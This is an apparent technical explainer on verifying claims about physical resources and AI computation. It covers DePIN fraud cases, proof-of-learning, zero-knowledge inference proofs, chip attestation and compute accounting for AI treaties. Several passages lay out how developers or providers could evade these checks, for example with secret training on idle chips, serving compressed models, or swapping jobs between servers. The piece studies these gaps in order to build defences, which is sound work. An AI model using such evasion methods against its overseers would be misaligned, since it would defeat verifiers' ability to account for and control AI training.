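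4. The site has no other source of power, such as a second cable or a generator.

If the site draws 10 megawatts through the meter and another 2 through an unmetered cable, the ledger omits 48 megawatt-hours a day, even though every reading on it is accurate and every signature is valid.

A better-made meter would protect the sensor and the key, but its buyers would have to trust the manufacturer. *Generalised DePIN Protocol* (2023) warns that attackers can compromise components in the factory or on the way to the customer, and that old hardware can develop weaknesses if nobody updates it. No meter can establish that it is on the right cable or that there is no other cable, so somebody has to inspect the building.

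Many blockchain oracles have several servers fetch the same fact independently and then combine their answers. Allen and colleagues explain that this protects authenticity, meaning that the data really came from the named source, as long as the share of dishonest servers stays below a limit, such as a third. The source itself can still be wrong, so if a meter is on the wrong cable, honest servers will all report the same wrong figure.

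A more independent source can help, such as the power company, which has its own meter and wants to bill for everything it supplies. The data centre could prove what the company's website shows for its account. A screenshot would not be enough, because it is easy to forge. The website's encryption isn't enough either, because the data centre and the website share the key that protects the page, and the data centre could use that key to fake a page.

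Allen and colleagues describe a method called DECO that solves this by splitting the customer's side of the key between the customer and an oracle. Neither has the whole key while the page is loading, so the customer can't forge the page. The customer can then prove a single statement about the bill, such as that last month's use was below 7,000 megawatt-hours, without revealing the rest. The bill still wouldn't include electricity from a generator behind the building.

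### io.net and the missing GPUs

Some networks already pay people based on such reports. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which members of the public run storage, radio or computing equipment and earn tokens for what they contribute. Their common name, DePIN, dates from 2022. Every participant has a reason to claim more equipment than they own, so these networks test in practice how well a ledger can keep track of hardware.

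The company io.net rents out computing power from GPUs that other people own. In April 2024, critics asked how many GPUs it really had. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, replied that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to the network, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The people behind them hoped to qualify for future rewards.

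The published count had also been far too high. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the network had recently shown more than half a million nodes. Tests reduced the number to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but cheats had inflated that figure too, and the company settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs. Some cheats used software that imitates a GPU, and others used leaked user identities to make fake nodes appear on the network's public display. Investors had valued the company at a billion dollars the month before.

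io.net's guide *What is Proof-of-Work?* describes a check that every device on the network now has to pass each hour. The device searches for a number that gives a hash with enough leading zeros, and the system confirms that it has as much memory as its owner claims. The memory test is there because a cheaper device may hash about as fast as an expensive one. A device that is busy with another job can fail, so the check also discourages owners from selling the same capacity twice.

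This is a sensible use of a floor, since io.net's customers want to be sure of getting at least what they pay for. But the check can occupy a device for up to 15 minutes an hour, a quarter of its time. If each check took 15 minutes and owners could choose when to run it, an owner could pass one GPU off as four by running the checks one after another. The network can prevent this by checking all of an owner's devices at once, but an owner with several accounts could still spread the checks out unless every account had to respond at the same time.

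### Helium and the false locations

Helium pays people to run small radio stations, called hotspots, that relay data from devices such as pet trackers. APNIC's *Measuring a decentralized network* (2022) reports that a hotspot cost about $400 and that the number of hotspots grew from about 20,000 in March 2021 to 400,000 by February 2022. Helium needed coverage before it could attract customers, so it paid hotspot owners for providing coverage as well as for relaying data.

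Its test was called Proof-of-Coverage. Each owner declared their hotspot's location. The hotspot periodically sent out a radio signal, or beacon, and other hotspots that heard it reported this as "witnesses". The sender and the witnesses earned tokens if their declared locations were at least 300 metres apart.

A radio report doesn't prove how far apart two hotspots are, however. RAKwireless' *What is Helium Network Gaming?* explains that hotspots supposedly in the Arctic Circle might all be running in one bedroom in a small American town. It also quotes Helium's chief executive on cheats who used "large-scale attenuator and resistor networks". An attenuator weakens a signal, so two hotspots on the same shelf can appear to be kilometres apart. The witnesses offered little protection, because one person could own them all. *Proof of Backhaul*, a 2022 paper on measuring internet bandwidth,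 finds the same weakness in existing speed tests, saying they cannot rule out collusion between the party under test and the testers.

By December 2021, the chief executive believed that cheating put honest owners at serious risk. The company built a "denylist" of suspect hotspots that would lose their rewards, although it conceded that "centralized controls for anti-gaming go against everything we stand for". In January 2022 the community voted to let the company keep running the list, so a network that was supposed to need no central authority relied on a company to judge which hotspots were genuine. Nova Labs, as the company is now called, said that it might not publish its detection methods, because cheats could learn from them.

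The list also included some hotspots by mistake. Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023) says that owners submitted far more appeals than the volunteer reviewers could handle, and that many appeals contained false information. Some wrongly listed hotspots stayed on the list for weeks or months. Helium therefore stopped hearing individual appeals in August 2023 and invited owners to challenge the detection methods instead.

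One of the new tests used NASA's elevation data. Helium drew a straight line between the declared locations of two hotspots and measured how much of the terrain rose above it. If a hotspot's signals seemed to pass through far more hillside than usual, its declared location was probably false. Another test compared which hotspots had witnesses in common. If A and B are the sets of witnesses for two hotspots, their similarity is the Jaccard index:

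J = (number of witnesses in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

Two hotspots with 20 witnesses each, 5 of them shared, have a similarity of 5/35, or about 0.14. Similarity normally falls as hotspots get farther apart. But hotspots in the same room have nearly the same witnesses, so their similarity stays high however far apart their reported locations are.

Cheaters could make honest hotspots fail these tests. They picked up an honest hotspot's beacon and sent it over the internet to distant partners, who reported hearing it. The honest hotspot then seemed to be transmitting through mountains. Hotspots with the best antennas were the most attractive targets. Helium's *IOT Denylist Refinement* (2023) concluded that there was probably no good way to tell from the available data which hotspots were to blame. It proposed instead to cancel the rewards for each impossible connection and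 let the hotspot earn from its other connections.

Timing offers stronger evidence of location, because no signal travels faster than light. If a device answers a server's random challenge within a thousandth of a second, it is at most 150 kilometres away. The device can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer, because it can't answer a random challenge before receiving it. *GPoS* (2025), a proposal for spreading a blockchain's nodes around the world, mentions a system that builds such delay measurements into its consensus protocol. The method locates whatever holds the device's key, so an owner who can copy the key to a computer near the server can still fake the device's location.

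False locations turned up again on Helium's newer mobile phone network, which paid extra for coverage in chosen areas. *HIP 125* (jhella and jaym2518, 2024) proposed letting the phone company that funded a bonus cancel it for suspect hotspots. Owners could appeal, and the company might then send someone to connect to the hotspot in person. Helium's *What is HIP-131?* describes a later rule requiring phone call records to confirm that hotspots in high-reward areas are providing service.

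Call records are better evidence than beacons because they involve a customer with no stake in the hotspot's rewards. Helium has gradually shifted its payments toward rewarding data use. Since September 2025, its mobile network has paid for data first and for coverage only from what is left, according to Helium's *How does HIP-147 affect me as a deployer?*. In 2026 the new chief executive, Di Dio, complained in *The Next Era of the Helium Network* that Proof-of-Coverage "still pays Hotspots for existing rather than for being useful" and proposed abolishing it. The proposal passed a vote shortly after the end of June, according to Blockworks Advisory's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026).

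HeliumGeek's *HIP 149 Passed* (2026) shows how much of the older network the change affected. On 24 June 2026, about 70% of the hotspots that earned rewards there (114,267 of 163,607) earned them from coverage alone. Payments were therefore only weakly tied to use, though this isn't evidence of fraud, since an honest hotspot may have no customers nearby. In August, Helium's advisory council recommended handing the older network to another operator, or closing it if no suitable operator wanted it.

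Paying for use doesn't prevent cheating either. In a case study of decentralised wireless networks, *Trust or Bust* (Shastri, Atrey and colleagues, 2025) found that dishonest providers could more than triple their earnings. When a network pays more for carrying data than customers pay to send it, a provider can cheat simply by acting as its own customer and keeping the difference. Di Dio acknowledges that Helium used to subsidise its payments in this way. Helium's new minimum payment depends on what phone companies actually pay.

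### Research on proofs about the physical world

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has a programme on this gap. ARIA (2025) notes that encryption and digital signatures "do not extend to the physical world" and suggests that new methods might draw on quantum physics or DNA, whereas today's cryptography relies on hard computations. ARIA (2026) invited bids for three research centres and smaller teams to work on the theory and on new ways to establish trust between AI agents that deal with physical things.

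One of the resulting centres is the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant. CCTI gives the example of a manufacturer's AI agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its company has a low carbon footprint, but the records behind the claim are confidential, and human auditors are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. The centre hypothesises that cryptographic proofs would let such agents reach agreements that they otherwise could not.

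CCTI plans to use attestations to tie each piece of data to its source, together with proofs to support conclusions from the data without revealing it. In the carbon example, a meter could sign the factory's energy use and a machine on the production line could sign the number of parts. The supplier would then prove in zero knowledge that the energy per part was below a limit. The buyer would learn nothing else about the factory and would not need to trust the supplier's arithmetic.

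The proof would still be only as reliable as the two readings. A supplier could pass the check by running half its machines from an unmetered generator, or by feeding the same part past the counter twice. Adding more sources makes cheating harder because the false figures then have to agree with one another. For instance, if the buyer also required signed delivery receipts from the supplier's other customers, the supplier could not inflate its output without those customers' help.

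## Proving that a declared computation is the one that ran

A meter or a proof of work gives evidence of how much computation a machine did, but not of what it computed. Some AI rules depend on what was computed. For example, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators rely on the developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

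Suppose a developer declares a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so this run took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Anyone can check the multiplication, but it is much harder to check that the model came from the declared data and procedure.

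A verifier can re-run samples of the work, ask for a mathematical proof, have a second party repeat the job, or rely on a signed statement from the chip.

### Re-running samples

Training is a long series of steps. In each one, the computer takes a batch of data, measures the model's errors on it and adjusts the weights slightly. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep a record of these steps, called a proof-of-learning, so that they could later show that a model was theirs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapts the idea to checking rules on large training runs:

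1. During training, the developer saves a full copy of the weights every k steps. This copy is a checkpoint. The developer also records the settings, the order of the data and the other numbers that the training program carries from step to step.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the whole record, such as a Merkle root.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the run, and the developer supplies the checkpoint and data for each.
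4. The verifier re-runs the k steps in each segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ by too much, the verifier rejects the record.

Checking 1% of the segments takes about 1% as much computing as the original run. Storage is a bigger burden. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes, so a thousand would take 140 terabytes.

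The record also has to cover training from the start. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, considers a developer who trains a model first on a private dataset and then on the trust's. A record of only the later steps would be accurate but would leave out most of the data and computing.

Researchers soon found ways to forge these early records with less computing than honest training takes. Later schemes therefore allow less mismatch and require the developer to commit to more in advance.

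*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In the paper's protocol, the trainer commits to a random seed before training. The seed generates the starting weights, so the trainer can't pass off secretly trained weights as random ones. The verifier also checks for temporary overfitting, where a model predicts examples unusually well just after training on them. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the batches that supposedly came just before it, the declared data is probably false. These checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

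However, a model that overfits to the declared data may also have been trained on other data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test often missed this additional data. Their system adds an entry to a signed hash chain for every training step, with fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after the step. The model fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared step between them.

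The system also re-runs a random 1% of the steps. A trainer who falsified 500 steps would escape this check less than 1% of the time, though one who falsified a single step would usually escape. Training a 2-billion-weight model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and makes the entries. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter this program, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a government or a large company.

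*ReplayAudit* (2026) covers larger models, but only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using special arithmetic that slowed each step by about 9% to 13%. The paper also removed parts of the record to see what cheating this would allow. A developer could swap in a different starting model unnoticed if the record had no commitment to the original, and could train on undeclared data if it had no commitment to each batch.

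To re-run a segment, the verifier needs the weights and the data, which are usually trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries re-run segments in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but they call this "a tall order".

### Why repeat runs differ

AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because they round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds two 4s to 1,000. If it adds them one at a time, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

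A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors. How it splits the sum depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it is handling together). A tiny difference in the result can change which token a language model picks, and every later token depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers.

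A dishonest provider could therefore save money by serving a compressed copy of a model, with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, and blame rounding for any differences. Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes compression from rounding.

Language models normally choose tokens partly at random. Most software does this by giving each possible token a score, adding a random number and picking the highest total. In the test, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they add the same random numbers. The verifier runs the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than writing the answer again, and calculates for each position

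d = (sᵥ + T·rᵥ) − (sₚ + T·rₚ)

where s is a token's score in the verifier's copy, r is its random number and T is the temperature, a setting for how random the answers should be. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have picked, and p marks the one the provider sent. If they are the same token, d is 0. Rounding can explain a small d, since the two tokens nearly tied, but not a large one.

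More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. By averaging d over 300 tokens, the test could distinguish 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different kinds of chip. For one 30-billion-weight model, the basic version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0.

In a more sensitive version, the provider also sends compressed samples of the model's internal values, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy. But these samples show only that the right model processed the text. A provider could produce the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards.

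In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of this variation isn't random. In tests on several NVIDIA GPUs, results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip model, software, number format and batch size were the same. The only exceptions came from a few routines in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A verifier can therefore expect an exact match if the provider avoids those routines and logs the batch size.

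The verifier can use a different chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several GPUs, and it reproduced a full pass through a 4-billion-weight model. Exact matching could also expose an extra request that a provider had hidden in a batch, since the added request would often change the rounding. This wouldn't always work, because batch size stopped affecting the results once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

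Another solution is to avoid rounding differences by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) uses this to get the same hash on a GPU and a CPU. The developer first has to convert the model to whole numbers, which can slightly change its answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

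A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier confirm a computation without repeating any of it. The prover does a great deal of extra computing to produce a short proof that anyone can check quickly.

The prover first rewrites the network as a list of equations, called constraints. Take a single artificial neuron with weights 3 and −2 that receives the inputs 5 and 4. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and replaces a negative total with 0:

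- a = 3 × 5
- b = −2 × 4
- s = a + b
- the pair (s, y) is in a table that lists the right output for every total

The only solution is a = 15, b = −8, s = 7 and y = 7, so a prover who claims an output of 9 can't satisfy all four constraints. In a real proof the weights are secret, and the prover shows that it knows values that satisfy every constraint and match a published commitment. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at 12.

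A large model needs far too many constraints to check one by one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that most provers for large models use sumcheck, a method that turns a claim about a huge sum of a function's values into a claim about its value at a single point. For example, suppose the prover claims that the four values of f(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + 1, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 12.

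1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the resulting formula, g(x) = 8x + 2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 10 = 12.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 58.
3. The prover sets x to 7 in f and sends h(y) = 14y + 22. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 22 + 36 = 58.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and calculates h(3) = 64. It then checks that f(7, 3) is also 64.

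To claim a total of 13, the prover would have to send a false g in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false g would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random point, and the error would carry through to the last step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In a real proof, the prover supplies the final value of f by opening its commitment to the weights.

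A valid inference proof shows that the committed weights give the stated output for the stated input. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a training proof can rule out swapped data, skipped or reordered updates and changed settings while keeping the data secret. It doesn't keep the training method secret, because the verifier has to know which procedure to check. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this method is often a trade secret too.

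The proof doesn't show that the computation needed a large model. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can declare a large network but choose its weights so that it behaves like a much smaller one. The proof also doesn't show when the computation ran or on which chip, and it may cover a whole-number copy of the model that differs slightly from the one customers use.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs of inference (running a finished model) have become much faster to produce. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the time to prove one token from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years. The newest system that Xia and colleagues list takes about 0.3 seconds.

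In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a proof system called FlashProve. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, for a model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times plain execution.

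In August, the company Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

Training proofs are further behind. Most cover only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights alone. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system called Kaizen that proves ordinary training, but it takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. These figures come from different hardware and settings, so they allow only a rough comparison:

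| What the proof covers | System | Model size (weights) | Proving time | Proof size | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | FlashProve | 400 billion | 110 tokens a second | – | 70–95× | Razzaq; Pogorelec |
| Generated text | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.35–7.92 MiB | – | noze |
| Generated text | DeepProve | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | 14–18 MB | 24–1,000× | Xia and colleagues |
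| One pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds | under 200 kB | 249–341× (one layer of a 7-billion model) | Xia and colleagues |
| One LoRA step | VeriLoRA | 13 billion | 327 seconds | – | about 1,000× (developers' figure); 5,000–11,100× (new measurement, 7-billion model) | Xia and colleagues |
| One ordinary training step | Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier | about 15 minutes | – | – | Liang and colleagues |
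| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds (main operations only) | – | – | Liang and colleagues |

Much of the slowdown arises because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and that the job fits on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

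Even if proving a computation took only 1,000 times as long as running it, one day of fine-tuning would take nearly three years to prove on the same machine. In April 2026, Ansari rated cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 ways to govern AI hardware. Two months later, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputed the common view that such proofs are impractical for the largest models.

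A developer can save a lot of work by proving a model's test score instead of its training. With zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The developer can't tune the model to the test, because the commitment comes first. Because the proof doesn't cover training, it takes the same time however long the training was, but it also provides no evidence of how much computing the training used.

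*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values of a run and reveal only a sample. For a 7-billion-weight model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the sample can miss an error, and it exposes some of the weights.

### Disputes with a referee

Refereed delegation avoids most of this cost by having two parties run the same job. A referee steps in only if their results differ, and has to repeat only a tiny part of the work. Suppose the job has a million training steps:

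1. Each party runs the job, hashes the state of the model after every step and commits to the list of hashes. If the final hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they don't match, the referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If those hashes are the same, the parties first diverged later in the run, and if not, they diverged earlier. Each question halves the range, so 20 questions are enough to find the first step on which they disagree.
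3. One step might consist of 10,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications. The same search finds the first disputed operation in 14 more questions.
4. The parties agree on the inputs to that operation, so the referee runs it and sees who was wrong.

A smart contract can act as the referee if the last piece in dispute is small enough. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, far too many for a blockchain. But each number in the result is a sum of only 4,096 products. The parties can point to one number they disagree on, and 12 more questions narrow the dispute to a single product. The contract then does one multiplication and one addition.

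The correct result wins as long as at least one party is honest. If the two collude, they can submit the same false result, and the referee never gets involved. Both parties also need the data and the weights, so a developer would have to share its secrets with a second company.

The method also requires the computation to be exactly repeatable. If two honest parties use chips that round differently, the search will find their first rounding difference, and the referee will blame one of them. *ReplayAudit* and the whole-number method both remove this problem, but they require slower steps or a converted model.

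Many blockchain projects use a cheaper version called "optimistic". One party runs the job and posts the result with a deposit. Others have a fixed time, such as a week, to challenge it, and a successful challenger wins the deposit. This avoids a second run only if nobody checks. Suppose checking costs $1,000 and the deposit is $50,000. A challenger motivated only by money will check only if the chance of fraud seems higher than 2%. If the threat of a challenge keeps fraud below that level, checking loses money on average, so these challengers stop checking and the threat weakens.

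*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) adds random zero-knowledge checks, so that detection doesn't depend entirely on challengers. Customers don't have to wait for the challenge period to end, because each answer comes with a supporting statement signed by the chip. In simulations, the system handled 99% as many requests as an ordinary centralized service, at an extra cost of $0.07 per request.

### Signed statements from the chip

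A trusted execution environment can produce evidence without anyone repeating or proving the work. Attestation has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads.
3. To rule out an old statement, the verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes.
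4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the software's hash with that of the published program.

This identifies the program but not the data it used or the results it produced. To cover those, the program also has to hash them and include the hashes in the signed statement. The verifier then has evidence that a particular program turned particular data into particular weights.

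The chip runs at nearly full speed, and companies already use the method to protect customers' prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that publish their code and keep public logs of attestations, so an auditor can later check what was running on a given day.

A verifier who relies on a trusted execution environment has to trust the chip's maker and the physical security of the machine. According to noze, NVIDIA's security paper for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what it protects against. That exclusion matters more when the verifier suspects the data centre's owner, who can open the machine at any time, than when a bank rents a server from a well-guarded data centre. Researchers have broken several of these environments, in some cases by attaching cheap equipment to the machine.

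Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. A chip could also contain a hidden flaw that someone added during design or manufacture, and nobody can repair such a flaw after the chip leaves the factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single inspection method good enough to rule out these flaws against a highly capable adversary.

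Sound hardware can also run a bad program. Miller describes a 2026 investigation in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. Three providers is a very small sample, but attestation would not prevent a leak caused by the attested program itself or by another company's server that handled the prompt first.

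### One job, checked four ways

Suppose a developer has two identical chips, A and B. The developer declares that chip A fine-tuned a public 7-billion-weight model for 10,000 LoRA steps of 2,048 tokens each, which took 45 minutes. It has committed to the starting weights, the data, the final weights and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

An inspector re-runs 20 of the 100 segments, using 9 minutes of chip time, and every checkpoint matches exactly. If ten segments had been false, this sample would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one.

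The developer also supplies a zero-knowledge proof of all 10,000 steps. Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds per step for a model of this size, so the proof takes about 29 days on one chip. The proof passes, and the inspector learns nothing about the data.

A second company then repeats the whole job in 45 minutes and gets the same final hash, so the referee isn't needed. If the hashes had differed, the referee would have found the first disputed step in 14 questions. Finally, chip A provides a signed statement with the hashes of the training program, the data and the final weights, which the inspector checks in under a second.

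Each result supports the claim that the job ran as stated, as long as its assumptions hold. The sample could miss a false segment, the proof relies on sound cryptography, the repeat run relies on the second company not colluding, and the signature relies on the chip being trustworthy.

None of the four checks would reveal that chip B had secretly trained a model in the same 45 minutes. The sampled segments, the proof, the second company's run and chip A's signature cover only the declared job, so they would be the same whether or not chip B was in use.

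The developer wouldn't need a second chip to train the finished model further in secret, because the declared job leaves chip A free for more than 23 hours of the day. The first three checks also don't show that chip A ran the declared job. The developer could have run it on a rented machine and used chip A for something else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. To rule out undeclared work, an inspector also has to know how many chips the developer has and account for the hours when those chips weren't running the declared job.

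## Accounting for all the computing power at a site

Compute accounting is the main proposal for showing that an AI developer used no more computing power than it declared. The verifier takes the most work the site's chips could have done and subtracts the work confirmed by checks on individual jobs. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the verifier doesn't need to know how it was used.

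### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues set out the method for rival governments that have agreed on rules for large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Developers and cloud companies would declare which chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier would then check four claims:

1. Declared work is as claimed. The model or its output really came from the stated data, code and computation.
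2. Declared work follows the rules. A developer could honestly declare a job that breaks them, such as training on prohibited biological data, and hope that nobody notices.
3. Known sites are fully accounted for. Nobody has used the declared chips for a large undeclared job.
4. There are no hidden sites, including scattered groups of chips that one owner could use together.

If all four claims are true, every large use of AI chips complies with the rules. A developer who wants to cheat will pick the claim that is easiest to fake, so the verifier's overall chance of catching them is roughly that of its weakest check. Suppose the verifier would catch a false training record 99% of the time but a hidden site only 30% of the time. The developer will build the hidden site, and the verifier's chance of catching them will be about 30%, however good its check on training records is.

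Small violations can also add up. For example, a developer could do half of a forbidden run at a hidden site and half at a known one. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

Some rules need fewer checks. Enforcing a cap on the number of chips a country may own requires a search for hidden sites, but not a check on what the chips are doing. A customer who only wants to know that a company ran the promised model can ignore undeclared work.

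### Why count compute

A verifier could try to account for some other ingredient of AI, such as electricity or algorithms. Baker and colleagues compare the options by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Tracking a specialised resource lets the verifier leave unrelated businesses alone, and a bulky resource is harder to hide.

High-end AI chips do well on both counts. Algorithms are specialised, but a developer can store them on a single drive. Datasets are also small, and smaller projects use similar ones. Electricity takes large equipment to generate, but it has many other uses, and a developer could spread its chips over many sites so that no site drew an unusual amount. Water is an even less useful indicator, because some data centres use little or none for cooling.

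The chip industry is also unusually concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a run that took 10,000 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A fixed limit on compute therefore allows more capable models every year, even if every developer obeys it.

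### A site with 10,000 chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year, using the formula

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

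Suppose a site has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an NVIDIA H100. At 40% utilisation, they can deliver

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days.

If the verifier confirms 95% of this, the unconfirmed 5% is about 5 × 10²³ operations a month, or 6 × 10²⁴ a year. At that rate, the gap at this one site would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for extra duties. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. These laws regulate large training runs rather than ban them, but a treaty could use similar numbers as limits.

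If a developer has 20 such sites, their gaps total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year, which is more than California's threshold. To keep the combined gap below 10²⁵, the verifier would have to account for 99.6% of the computing at all 20 sites. An error rate that is acceptable for one site may therefore be too high for a whole country.

### Estimating the work from outside

The 40% in this calculation is an estimate. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software, and that there is no simple way to measure it. They outline three ways to deal with this, using sensors attached to the chips or servers.

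The simplest is to count the hours when chips were active and assume that the developer ran its declared jobs efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The example site has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. Suppose the verifier confirms 9.85 × 10²⁴ declared operations. At 40% utilisation, these would take 6.84 million chip-hours, or 95% of the total. But if the developer has secretly improved its software and reaches 50% utilisation, they took only 5.47 million. That leaves 1.73 million chip-hours for secret work, enough for 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or six times what the verifier would calculate for the remaining 5%.

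To be safe, the verifier could assume 50% efficiency. An honest developer that reached only 40% could then account for just 76% of its chip-hours and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

Power readings offer another estimate. If P is the power a chip draws at each moment and E is the number of operations it gets from each joule, then

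total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

A chip that draws 700 watts and does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. But this efficiency changes with the number format, the amount of data the chip moves to and from memory, its clock speed and its temperature, so the same power reading might fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference.

A developer could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose that in an hour, using the same power, server X can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while server Y can do 200 units of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 units of A on server X and 100 of B on server Y. It actually runs B on X and A on Y, completes 200 units of each job, and keeps half the work secret. To prevent this, the verifier can require developers to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

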